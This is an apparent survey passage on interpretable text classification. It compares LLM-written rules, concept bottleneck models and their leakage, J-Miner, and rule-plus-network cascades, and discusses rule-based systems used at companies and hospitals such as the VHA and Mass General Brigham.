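Scout's costs include writing the rules. Scout saved the most on court opinions, where it cost $0.0004 per document, compared with $0.24 for a full reading. On company filings, Scout was about 4 points less accurate than a full reading.

In Scout, a language model still produces every answer, so the results don't show that rules can be as accurate as a language model. A person can see which passage an answer came from, which makes it easier to check, but cannot trace how the model got from the passage to the answer. The experiment shows that short programs can reliably find the right place in long, similar documents. Programs that also had to state the answer did much worse, and Lin and colleagues found Scout 61% more accurate than the best earlier method of that kind.

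### Whose knowledge the rules contain

Language models can write rules using what they already know about a subject as well as the training examples. Kumar and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They replaced the names of the datasets, columns, classes and categories in eight tables with meaningless codes, so that the model could no longer tell that a column gave a person's education or age. With 250 training cases, CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which doesn't use names, had an error of 23.1%. CLIPPER's whole advantage over SLIPPER on tables at this training size therefore seems to come from knowing what the names mean.

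Researchers can't hide the meaning of words in the same way without destroying the text, but another result supports the same conclusion. When Kumar and colleagues restricted CLIPPER to SLIPPER's conditions, which only test whether certain words are present, its average error on the five text datasets was 16.4%, compared with 14.8% with regexes and 26.0% for SLIPPER. Most of CLIPPER's lead therefore comes from choosing better words rather than from more flexible patterns. SLIPPER can use "superb" as a sign of a good review only if the word occurs in the training reviews, while a language model can add it to a list that starts with "excellent".

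Contamination is a possible problem, because the five datasets have been public for years and the language model may have been trained on them, labels included. The risk is smaller than when a model answers the test questions itself, because a handful of regexes can't store the labels of hundreds of test texts. But the model might have learned which words are most useful in a particular dataset.

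To check this, Kumar and colleagues used 1,138 abstracts of economics papers on inflation, which other researchers had labelled by whether the paper used machine learning. The labels became public in February 2025, after the model's training data ended, although the abstracts themselves are older.

| Method | Error, 50 training texts | Error, 750 training texts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with regexes | 13.2% | 6.9% |
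| CLIPPER with single words | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| SLIPPER | 17.7% | 8.4% |

CLIPPER still wins with regexes, but with 750 texts its lead over SLIPPER is only 1.5 points, and it loses if it can use only single words. Contamination could explain why the lead was so much larger on the older datasets, but so could the difference in task. Papers that use machine learning tend to contain a few technical terms, which SLIPPER can find by counting once it has enough abstracts. Reviewers have many more ways to express pleasure or disappointment, so outside knowledge of words should help more with reviews. CLIPPER's lead is largest with 50 texts, when counting works least well, which fits this second explanation, but one dataset isn't enough to distinguish it from contamination.

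RuleChef can also learn without human labels, by recording another model's answers. After it observed 50 of a language model's answers to banking queries, its 40 rules matched 49.5% of the test queries with 96% precision. The rules reproduce part of the model's behaviour in readable form, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

Rules written by a language model are most useful where writers use a few standard forms, as with dates, laboratory values and queries that contain a fixed term, and where a few hundred labelled texts are available to test the rules. They are less suitable for names in running text or complaints in the customer's own words, where the tests against networks show that rules miss much more. The labelled texts can correct the model's assumptions only where they contain a counterexample. A language model put "Parliament" on RuleChef's list of institutions, for example,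 and a person who reads the rules has to judge such choices as well as what the rules took from the data.

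## Hybrids that keep a neural network at prediction time

A neural network that runs alongside a readable part can handle the less common wordings that written rules miss. In a concept bottleneck, a network scores each text on a list of named concepts, and a simple formula turns the scores into a label. In a cascade, rules label the texts they match and a network labels the rest. Both designs are still partly unreadable, the bottleneck in how it scores the concepts and the cascade in how it labels texts that no rule matches.

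### How a concept bottleneck works

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, turned pretrained language models into classifiers with a readable last step. They call the result CB-LLM and build it as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts that are typical of each class. For Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, the 248 concepts include "overpriced" and "amazing flavors".
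2. A sentence-embedding network turns every concept and every training text into a vector. The product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text, so nobody has to label concepts by hand.
3. A program corrects these scores using the text's true class.
4. A language model such as RoBERTa, with an extra layer on top, learns to produce the corrected scores from the text alone.
5. A linear layer learns a weight for each concept and class, with a penalty that keeps many of the weights at zero.

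For a new text, the classifier sets negative concept scores to zero, multiplies the others by their weights and adds up the products. Suppose a review praises the lobster but complains about the bill, and "overpriced" scores 0.9, "amazing flavors" 0.5 and "generous portion sizes" 0.2. If their weights towards "negative" are 2, −1.5 and −1, the total is 1.8 − 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.85, and the review counts as negative. Someone who thinks price should not matter can delete the weight for "overpriced", which changes the total to −0.95, so the review counts as positive.

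Sun and colleagues made this edit on the Yelp data, and 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A second language model classified 79% of them as complaining about prices. In the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the score for "overpriced" was responding to something else. A person reading CB-LLM can't tell which, because they can follow the sum exactly but can't see how RoBERTa produced a concept score such as 0.9.

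### CB-LLM against ordinary fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues compared CB-LLM with the same language models fine-tuned in the usual way. Besides Yelp, they used film reviews (SST-2), news in four topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia).

| Accuracy | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
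| RoBERTa, CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-2, CB-LLM without correction | 88.7% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| GPT-2, CB-LLM with correction | 90.7% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 91.5% | 97.6% | 94.5% | 99.1% |

Without the correction, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 points. With it, the largest gap is 0.6 points for RoBERTa and 1.9 for GPT-2, and CB-LLM is slightly ahead in a few cases.

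However, the correction makes these results hard to interpret. ChatGPT lists the concepts separately for each class, so every concept belongs to one class, and the program sets its score to zero in all training texts of the other classes. A negative review that praises the lobster gets a zero for "amazing flavors". To reproduce such scores for a new text, the language model has to work out the class first. "Amazing flavors" then comes to mean something like "praises the food in a review that is positive overall". (Training achieves this only in part. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, "amazing flavors" still had some influence in a review that the model classed as negative.)

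The correction thus adds information about the label to the concept scores, so the corrected scores should be expected to predict the label well. The uncorrected figures are probably a better measure of how well the named concepts themselves predict the label.

Even without this problem, high accuracy would be weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes bottlenecks made of random, meaningless combinations of a network's internal numbers. On a set of images in 100 categories, they were about as accurate as bottlenecks with the same number of named concepts. CB-LLM uses 208 concepts to separate two classes of film review, so the same test would be well worth running on text.

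Sun and colleagues also paid workers to rate how well the texts that scored highest on each concept fitted the concept's name. CB-LLM received an average rating of 4.12 out of 5. These ratings cover only the clearest cases, so they provide little evidence about the scores of texts in which the concept should be absent.

### Yes-or-no concepts

A language model can also answer a yes-or-no question for each concept, as GPT-4 did in Ludan and colleagues' text bottleneck models. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), these models add concepts in rounds. In each round, a program trains a simple model on the answers, finds the texts with the largest errors, and has the language model propose new concepts from them. The method needs so many calls to the language model that the tests used only about 250 texts.

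Sun and colleagues built a reduced version, in which Llama3-8B gave yes-or-no concept labels to only 1,000 texts per dataset. With RoBERTa, it was between 0.7 and 5.4 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. They write that CB-LLM beats this version significantly even without the correction. Their GPT-2 figures support that, but with RoBERTa the reduced version was more accurate on every dataset except AG News.

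Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used only ten yes-or-no features, so a person can take in the model at a glance. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the features and answered them for each text, and logistic regression learned the weights. In each of 15 rounds, the program gave Haiku a list of which classes had been confused, how often each feature was true of each class, and how much accuracy fell when a feature was removed. Haiku then kept the best features and replaced others. When the task was to sort online comments by emotion, it dropped "presence of exclamation marks", which was true of several emotions, and added a feature for concrete threats, which points to anger.

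| Accuracy | AG News (4 topics) | GoEmotions (7 emotions) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on single words | 80.0% | 31.3% |
| Ten features, first version | 82.7% | 34.7% |
| Ten features, after the rounds | 81.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 answering directly | 89.7% | 38.7% |

The revisions helped with emotions, where the class names don't show how annotators distinguished the classes. On AG News they made no real difference, and the features stayed about 8 points behind the model's direct answers. Each test used only 100 texts, repeated over three splits, so the 2.3-point lead on emotions could easily be chance. The comparison also slightly favours the features, because that method used 400 labelled texts and the direct answers used none.

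The third dataset consisted of credit reports written out as text. On it, the ten features reached 69.0%, while the model's direct answers reached 50.7%, about the same as guessing between the two classes. In those answers, the model labelled about four in five applicants a risk.

This design needs one call to the language model per text at prediction time, the same as asking the model for a direct answer. The opaque part is now how the model reaches its ten answers. These are easier to check than a score of 0.9, because a person can read the text and see whether it contains a threat, for example.

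Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, search for concepts more carefully, and often keep only about five. Their program drops one concept and shows the language model half of the data, from which the model proposes replacements. The other half decides. In the simplest version, the program computes how probable the labels in that half are with the new concept and with the old one, and accepts the new concept with probability

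min(1, probability with the new concept / probability with the old concept).

The search always accepts a better concept, and half the time it accepts one that makes the labels half as probable, which keeps it from settling too early. Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data the search ends up at the most predictive concepts, even if the language model's proposals are poor on average. The proof covers only the choice of concepts, not whether the model answers the questions correctly.

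### Leakage

Feng and colleagues prefer yes-or-no answers because graded scores can carry information that isn't part of the concept they are named for, a problem called leakage. For example, a person would score "gray breast" as 0 for a bird with a blue breast. A network may give it 0.2 because blue is somewhat like gray, or because the bird's head is gray. The next layer can then use that 0.2 as a clue to the species, even though "gray breast" should be false.

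Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a clear case in news articles. Early in training, their network correctly scored "athletic performance" highest for sports articles. But its scores for food, music and technology articles also differed noticeably from one another, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics.

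As a simplified example, suppose a classifier has only this one concept and must sort articles into four equally common topics. With a true yes or no, it can recognise sport but must guess among the other three, so it is right at most 50% of the time. If it instead receives a score of 0.9 for sport, 0.3 for food, 0.2 for music and 0.1 for technology, it can be right every time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts, so leakage here is 50 percentage points.

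That limit is rarely known in practice. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced a score that looks at each concept separately, which Moreau and colleagues write as

CTL = max(0, ( *I*(predicted concept; class) − *I*(true concept; class) ) / *H*(class) ).

*H* is the number of bits needed to state the class, and *I* is how many of those bits the concept reveals. For four equally common topics, *H* is 2. The true answer about athletics reveals 0.81 bits and the leaky score reveals all 2, so CTL is (2 − 0.81) / 2 = 0.59.

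Leakage is easy to miss because it does not directly affect the model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. A blunter test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and train again. This makes the concepts meaningless, so a bottleneck that doesn't leak should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such tests on images. Models with yes-or-no concepts showed no sign of leakage, while the "label-free" design, which uses graded scores, leaked strongly. CB-LLM borrows its method of training concept scores from that design.

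### Accuracy when leakage is controlled

Moreau and colleagues tested several bottlenecks on text, all built on CLIP, a network that processes both text and images. The simplest way to control leakage is independent training, in which the final layer is trained on the true concept values instead of the network's scores, so it can't learn to use information leaked through those scores. Their own design, f-CBM, instead adds an estimate of CTL to the quantity that training minimises. Leakage is also more likely when the final layer is too simple to use the concepts well, so f-CBM replaces each weight in that layer with a curve.

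| | AG News: accuracy | AG News: CTL | DBpedia: accuracy | DBpedia: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a bottleneck | 90.6% | – | 100.0% | – |
| Label-free | 91.0% | 0.212 | 99.2% | 0.383 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 | 99.3% | 0.448 |
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.028 | 97.3% | 0.027 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 | 99.2% | 0.003 |

(The 100% for DBpedia is odd, since a larger version of the same network scored 99.3%.)

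On AG News, the two leaky designs are as accurate as the network without a bottleneck. Independent training removes most of the leakage but lowers accuracy by about 4 points there and 2 on DBpedia. With f-CBM, this loss almost disappears. Part of the loss under independent training may therefore come from its simple final layer, or from training that layer on perfect concept values and then using it on imperfect ones.

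The low CTL of f-CBM calls for some caution, because training minimised nearly the same quantity that the test measured. CTL also measures leakage one concept at a time, and many small leaks can add up. On a third dataset, of news articles with pictures, f-CBM used 195 concepts to predict four topics and had an average CTL of 0.005. If the topics are equally common, that is 0.01 bits per concept. Together, the 195 concepts could leak up to 1.95 bits, nearly the 2 bits needed to identify the topic.

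Moreau and colleagues' other test is evidence against such a hidden leak. On the same dataset, they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true ones, a few at a time. If a model relies on leaked information, this removes the information, and accuracy should fall. CT-CBM's accuracy did fall, but f-CBM's kept rising, as expected if its concepts carry roughly the information they should.

The remaining weakness is that no person labelled the "true" concept values. For the two text datasets, a small language model generated them, using the method of Bhan, Choho and colleagues in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*. If those labels already contain hints about the topic, CTL doesn't count them as leakage. Both tasks are also easy, in that a topic and its typical concepts are almost the same thing. On photographs of birds, where the concepts are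 details such as the colour of a wing, f-CBM was 12 points less accurate than the network without a bottleneck.

### J-Miner: finding readable variables inside a classifier

J-Miner starts from a classifier that somebody has already trained and looks for something like a bottleneck inside it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, for each of six tasks with two classes. J-Miner then works as follows:

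1. At each word of a text, a method called the Jacobian lens translates the network's internal state into the vocabulary words that it points to most strongly.
2. The program lists these words for every text, leaving out the names of the classes.
3. It ranks each word by how much more often it turns up when the classifier gives one answer than when it gives the other. If "cash" turned up in 70% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 5% of the rest, the difference would be 65 points. The top 16 words become the variables.
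4. It fits a scorecard, which adds a weight for every variable that is present, to the classifier's answers instead of the human labels.

For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted the same kind of scorecard to 16 words that occur in the text. Fidelity here means agreement with the fine-tuned classifier.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, words in the text | Fidelity, internal variables | Accuracy, internal variables |
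|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 78.7% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| IMDb reviews | 94.5% | 69.8% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 61.0% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 92.0% | 71.7% | 88.8% | 86.3% |

A single internal variable reproduces 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, which is a higher share than 16 literal words reproduce. Always giving the more common answer would reproduce about 54%.

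The internal variables do so well because they mostly don't depend on the words they are named after. Only about 10% of their activations occur in texts that contain the corresponding word. When Gao and colleagues ignored those activations and refitted the scorecards, fidelity fell by 0.2 points, but it fell to 63.3% when they kept only those activations.

This also limits how readable the scorecard is. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is active, apparently because of "soooo". A person who reads "amazing" on the scorecard would expect praise. The scorecard still comes out negative because "bad" and "worse" are also active and outweigh it. As in a concept bottleneck, a person can read the sum but not the values that go into it, because getting them requires running the language model.

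### What fidelity shows

An average fidelity of 88.8% means that a short formula predicts most of the classifier's answers on texts like those in the test. Fidelity does not measure accuracy. The scorecards were on average about 6 points less accurate than the classifiers they imitate, and 15 points less accurate on sarcasm.

Agreement also doesn't show that the scorecard has captured what is peculiar to this classifier, because two models that are both usually right will usually agree. The classifier's mistakes are more informative. On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, the scorecards gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time. Gao and colleagues then kept the variables but refitted the weights to the human labels, and the new scorecards gave the same wrong answer 63.7% of the time. Learning the weights from the classifier's answers therefore added very little, and most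 of the agreement on mistakes seems to come from the variables and from misleading texts.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the variables contribute to the classifier's decisions. They deleted the words at which the most influential variable was active and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction that the scorecard predicted. This happened about 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. In one text that the classifier labelled toxic, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words reversed the label. This is reasonable evidence that the variables point to relevant words, although deleting a word usually changes several variables at once.

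Another experiment shows most plainly how fidelity can mislead. Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, so that the scorecard could run without the original classifier. The small network got all 16 right on only 18.4% of the texts, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained it to predict the classifier's verdict, its variables became less accurate overall and fidelity rose again, to 93.3%. This is another case of leakage, because the small network had learned to shift the variables towards the verdict, which made the scorecard agree with the classifier more often but made its entries less informative about what was happening inside the classifier.

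### Cascades

A cascade keeps its readable part free of such problems by using that part alone for some decisions. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, put a small set of rules in front of an opaque model. If a rule matches an input, the rule's label is final; otherwise, the opaque model provides the label. Wang and Lin call the share of inputs that the rules label the model's "transparency", but "share explained" is less confusing because each decision is either fully readable or not readable at all.

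Let *c* be the share explained, *r* the rules' accuracy on those inputs, *m* the opaque model's accuracy on the same inputs, and *u* its accuracy on the others. Then

accuracy of the cascade = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

accuracy of the opaque model alone = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

difference = *c* × (*r* − *m*).

The rules don't reduce the hybrid's accuracy as long as they are as accurate as the opaque model on the inputs they take over, even if they would do badly on the rest.

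Wang and Lin's program looks for rules that minimise

error + α₁ × size of the rule set − α₂ × share explained.

With α₂ = 0.05, for example, the program accepts one more percentage point of error if the rules handle at least 20 more percentage points of the inputs. Raising α₂ in steps gives a series of cascades. Wang and Lin plot the accuracy of these cascades against the share of inputs the rules handle and call the resulting curve the efficient frontier. It runs from the opaque model alone at 0% to a fully readable model at 100%.

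The shape of this curve shows the trade-off for a particular task. On survey data about young people's exposure to violence, two rules with seven conditions between them decided 80% of the cases, and the cascade was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the opaque model alone. Accuracy dropped quickly when the rules decided more than 80%. On census data, the curve was nearly flat up to about 50%. On data about coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily from the start.

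Wang and Lin also tried two text tasks. One was to predict whether a Yelp review of a doctor had received a "useful" vote. As the rules decided a larger share of the reviews, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. In one cascade, four rules decided 64.9% of the reviews, and the cascade as a whole was right on 60.5% of all reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The rules are easy to read but hard to make sense of. For example, one classifies a review as useful if it contains "age" and not "worth". The other task was to predict from critics' reviews whether a film would make money. The cascades slightly outperformed the opaque model on this task when the rules decided a small share of the films, but the test had only 124 films, so a single film changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

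The opaque models in these tests worked from word counts, and a modern language model would probably be harder to match. The method works with any model because it needs only the model's answers. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) introduced HybridCORELS, which lets users precisely control the share of predictions its rules explain and can prove that those rules are optimal. It performed as well as an opaque model alone, and sometimes better.

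### A cascade for banking queries

RuleChef's results on bank customers' queries are enough to estimate how a cascade with a current language model would do. The rules matched 62.5% of the queries with a precision of 97.6%, and a prompted language model was right on 98%. If the language model took the unmatched queries, the cascade's accuracy would be

0.625 × 97.6% + 0.375 × 98% = 97.8%.

This is almost the same as for the language model alone, but more than three-fifths of the answers are traceable to a rule and require no call to the model.

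The calculation assumes that the leftover queries are no harder for the language model than the average query, but they may well be harder, since the rules have already handled the standard wordings. The test results limit how far off the estimate can be. The rules made three mistakes on 125 queries, and the language model made about four on all 200. The cascade would therefore be right on between 193 queries (96.5%), if all four of those mistakes were among the 75 leftovers, and 197 (98.5%), if none were. At worst, it would be 1.5 points less accurate than the language model alone.

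A cascade is also easy to repair when its language model gets a certain kind of query wrong, because someone can write a rule for those queries that takes precedence over the model. (The two-stage soft matcher in the few-shot experiments has the same structure.) However, the queries that no readable rule handles are the unusual ones, and a customer or an auditor may want an explanation most for those.

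Relation extraction is less favourable, because most sentences state no relation and ordinary rules don't cover them. Tang and Surdeanu's hand-written rules for TACRED had a recall of 24.2% and a precision of 85.8%. If about 2,000 of 10,000 sentences stated a relation, the rules would find 484 of those and wrongly match about 80 others. They would therefore explain less than 6% of the 10,000 decisions, and a network would have to make the rest. Raising that share much would require rules that also exclude relations, for example because the two entities have the wrong types.

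## Evidence from systems in use: companies and hospitals

Most of the results so far come from experiments on public datasets. Organisations that rely on these systems process their own texts, and they care about running costs, privacy and changing requirements as well as accuracy.

### Research papers and commercial products in 2013

The best-known evidence about companies is more than a decade old. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, compared published research on entity extraction with the products companies sold. They found 177 entity extraction papers from three leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. They also started from a list of 54 vendors and classified 41 products, using analysts' reports and the vendors' own literature.

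| | Rules only | Rules and machine learning | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| Products, all vendors | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Products, large vendors | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Both counts are rough. Many researchers played down the rules in their systems by calling them something else, such as "seed dictionaries", so Chiticariu and colleagues found it hard to separate hybrids from pure machine learning. Their commercial count covers products, not customers, and they did not measure any product's accuracy. They also had a stake in the argument, since all three worked at IBM, which sold three of the products and which they class as a vendor of purely rule-based systems.

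They explain the gap by saying that researchers and companies count costs and benefits differently. Researchers measure precision and recall on a fixed set of labelled texts. In business, the meaning of a term like "revenue" varies between companies, and some mistakes matter more than others. Lawyers searching a company's emails for evidence, for example, care much more about the names of executives than about other people's names. Requirements also change. If a customer decides that names should no longer include titles such as "Dr", developers can delete a few rules from a rule-based system, but they would have to retrain a machine-learning model.

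Chiticariu and colleagues accept the usual complaint that writing rules is tedious, but they argue that researchers overlook the work that machine learning requires, such as choosing a model, designing its input features and collecting labelled data. They add that rules run faster and need less memory.

Some of these reasons are weaker now than in 2013. Pretrained networks have largely removed the need to design features by hand, and a user can tell a language model to leave out titles without retraining it. The survey therefore isn't good evidence about what companies use today, though people have continued to cite it that way. Tang and Surdeanu (2021), in *Interpretability Rules*, wrote that rule-based methods "remain widely used in industry" and cited only this survey, which predates BERT.

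Hospitals provide more recent evidence, because their researchers often publish comparisons of rules and networks on the same records.

### Stress tests at the Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest integrated health system in the United States, uses rules to help check whether patients needed an invasive heart examination. For patients with stable disease, the examination is appropriate only if an earlier test, usually a stress test, found ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). Doctors record that finding in free text.

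Cave, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models and natural language processing to classify ischemia status*, wrote 130 rules for these reports and added 227 general rules about medical context from an existing package. The context rules matter because similar phrases can have opposite meanings. "Moderate area of reversibility" indicates ischaemia, while "fixed perfusion defects are seen" does not. They also trained four models related to BERT. A cardiologist labelled 654 reports, and 99 of these were used for the final test.

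The rules and the best network, ClinicalBERT, each classified 93 of the 99 reports correctly. The rules missed one case of ischaemia and raised five false alarms, while ClinicalBERT missed none and raised six. Their F1 scores were 92.5% and 92.7%. The other three networks scored between 82% and 90%.

Cave and colleagues then ran the rules on all 1,692,171 reports from 13 years, and the VHA now uses the system to assess the quality of care. The rules flagged 21.3% of the reports. Their precision on the full collection may be well below the 88.1% in the test, because the researchers had added reports likely to show ischaemia to the labelled data. If the rules made errors at the same rates on the full collection, about 15% of all reports would actually show ischaemia and a third of the flagged ones would be false alarms. The true share of false alarms is probably smaller, because the researchers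 found the extra reports by searching for suspicious phrases, and the negative ones among them were probably harder to classify than most negative reports.

The scores were almost equal, so the choice depended on other considerations. The network needed too much computing power to run on the full collection, privacy law ruled out many cloud services, and the rules show which phrases led to each decision. The VHA's use of rules is therefore good evidence that they were accurate enough for this job, but not that they were more accurate than the alternatives. Elsewhere, rules may also stay in use out of habit, because replacing a working system costs money. Distrust of language models can be another reason, as when METR used regexes to sort AI agents' messages in the 2026 investigation that Kumar and colleagues cite.

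The privacy argument is weaker than it was, since hospitals can now run fairly strong language models on their own computers.

### Blood clot symptoms at three hospital groups

Developers can keep adjusting rules until they suit one hospital's notes, so a test at another hospital is more informative. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (Novoa-Laurentiev, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of VTExt, a set of rules that finds symptoms of blood clots in notes from primary care visits. VTExt helps measure how often doctors diagnose clots late, and it is the first language-processing program in a nationally endorsed American quality measure based on electronic records.

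VTExt looks for symptoms on a list that doctors helped compile. "Cough" counts on its own, but "swelling" counts only if a relevant part of the body, such as the leg, appears nearby. Other rules look for words, such as "denies", that cancel a symptom. The developers tuned the rules at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area. In each of 26 rounds, they ran the rules on new notes, had a trained reviewer check every sentence, and corrected the rules that had caused errors.

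Precision rose from 50% in the first round to 100% in the last, and recall from 86% to 100%. The perfect final scores are partly luck. Each round covered only 10 to 15 notes, and the developers planned to stop once precision reached 95%, so the last round was likely to be unusually good. On notes from patients who had no clot, precision reached only 85%.

The University of Kentucky and Penn State Health then tested VTExt on sentences from their own notes, which their staff had labelled. For comparison, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues trained a clinical version of BERT and several simpler models on the Boston notes. The best of the simpler models was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and here took single words as its input.

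| System | Kentucky: precision | Kentucky: recall | Penn State: precision | Penn State: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTExt (rules) | 100% | 66% | 98% | 61% |
| Clinical BERT | 100% | 42% | 90% | 55% |
| XGBoost | 98% | 60% | 87% | 58% |

The rules' recall fell by about a third outside the hospital where they were developed, but they still did better than the networks and trees trained on that hospital's notes. This is some of the best evidence that rules can transfer between organisations at least as well as a trained network. The developers left out language models because the project had started in 2020 and the other hospitals lacked the time and money to test them.

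VTExt missed a bruise that a doctor had called a "black and blue area" because the phrase was not on its list. A hospital could fix this error by adding the phrase. BERT missed swelling of the "malleoli" (the bony bumps on either side of the ankle), apparently because the word was absent from its training data. Some other symptoms appeared in that data mostly as ones the patient did not have, so BERT tended to treat them as absent everywhere.

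The paper concludes that VTExt's sensitivity (recall) is high enough to ensure it identifies most patients with symptoms. That does not follow from a recall of 61% to 66% on sentences. It may still be true, because the quality measure requires only that a note mention at least one symptom, and many notes probably mention several. But nobody measured recall for whole notes at the two outside hospitals.

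### Radiology reports written from a template

The labels used to train medical imaging models often come from radiologists' reports. In 2019 researchers at Stanford released the CheXpert labeler, which uses rules to mark 14 findings in chest X-ray reports as present, absent or uncertain. CheXbert, a BERT network released in 2020, was more accurate than the rules. It was trained first on the rules' output, a form of weak supervision, and then on a smaller set of reports labelled by radiologists.

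Language models have outperformed rules even on reports that follow a template. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, studied 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, from a radiology service in the Heidelberg region that covers 14 hospitals. The template has 14 fields with prescribed kinds of answer, but doctors can edit the text afterwards. The rules accept a field only if it contains exactly one permitted value and is consistent with the other fields. They rejected 769 of 40,922 entries, but two radiologists worked out the correct value for 647 of those from the text.

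| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 98.5% | 81% |
| Eight radiologists | 99.5% | 92% |
| Falcon3-10b (open-weight model) | 99.5% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 98% |
| Rules, then a language model for rejected entries (median of 22 models) | 99.8% | 99% |

The rules' F1 is much lower than their accuracy, presumably because the calculation gives extra weight to rare values.

Fink and colleagues defined the correct answers in a way that favours the rules. They treated every value that the rules had accepted as correct, so the rules could lose points only on entries they had rejected, and a language model that disagreed with an accepted value was automatically marked wrong. This makes the language models' lead over the rules more convincing, but the cascade's lead in the last row less certain. The researchers checked 400 accepted values and found no errors, but that is still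 consistent with an error rate of up to 0.75%, and the cascade leads the best language models by only 0.3 points.

These rules are more useful than their F1 score indicates, because they almost never gave a wrong value and a user would know which 2% of the entries still needed attention.

### Fixed formats and judgements from context

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the information sought. The study used 773 notes from Japanese clinics about patients with fever or a suspected infection. Physicians read the 622 training notes and wrote regexes for each item. The researchers compared these regexes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model given 18 examples in its prompt, and Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model they trained further on 500 notes. The 151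 test notes came from other patients at the same clinics.

| F1 by type of information | Regexes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 27B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, muscle and joint pain | 92.6% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Respiratory symptoms | 89.2% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Headache and dizziness | 87.9% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Body temperature | 85.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| Digestive symptoms | 74.6% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
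| Appearance of the throat | 73.1% | 82.4% | 91.5% |
| Other symptoms | 53.3% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Vaccinations | 43.7% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Date the illness began | 16.8% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Average | 68.5% | 87.5% | 90.6% |

Vaccinations and the date of onset account for about 60% of the gap between the regexes and Claude. Without those two items, the regexes would average 79% and Claude 89%. The regexes do nearly as well as the language models on common complaints such as fatigue and cough, probably because doctors record them in a few standard words.

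The date of onset scores so badly because its format is less fixed than it looks. A note may give it as "yesterday morning", and the program must then work out the calendar date from the date of the visit. A regex cannot do that, but a short program could handle the most common expressions, so the physicians' choice of tool explains part of this failure.

In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. They wanted to know the age at which patients were diagnosed with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Some notes state the age, but others give the year of diagnosis or how long the patient has had the disease. On 80 notes labelled by a researcher, rules had an F1 of 82% and GPT-4 had 93%. Both had a precision of 87%, but GPT-4 found every age in the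 notes, while the rules found 78% of them.

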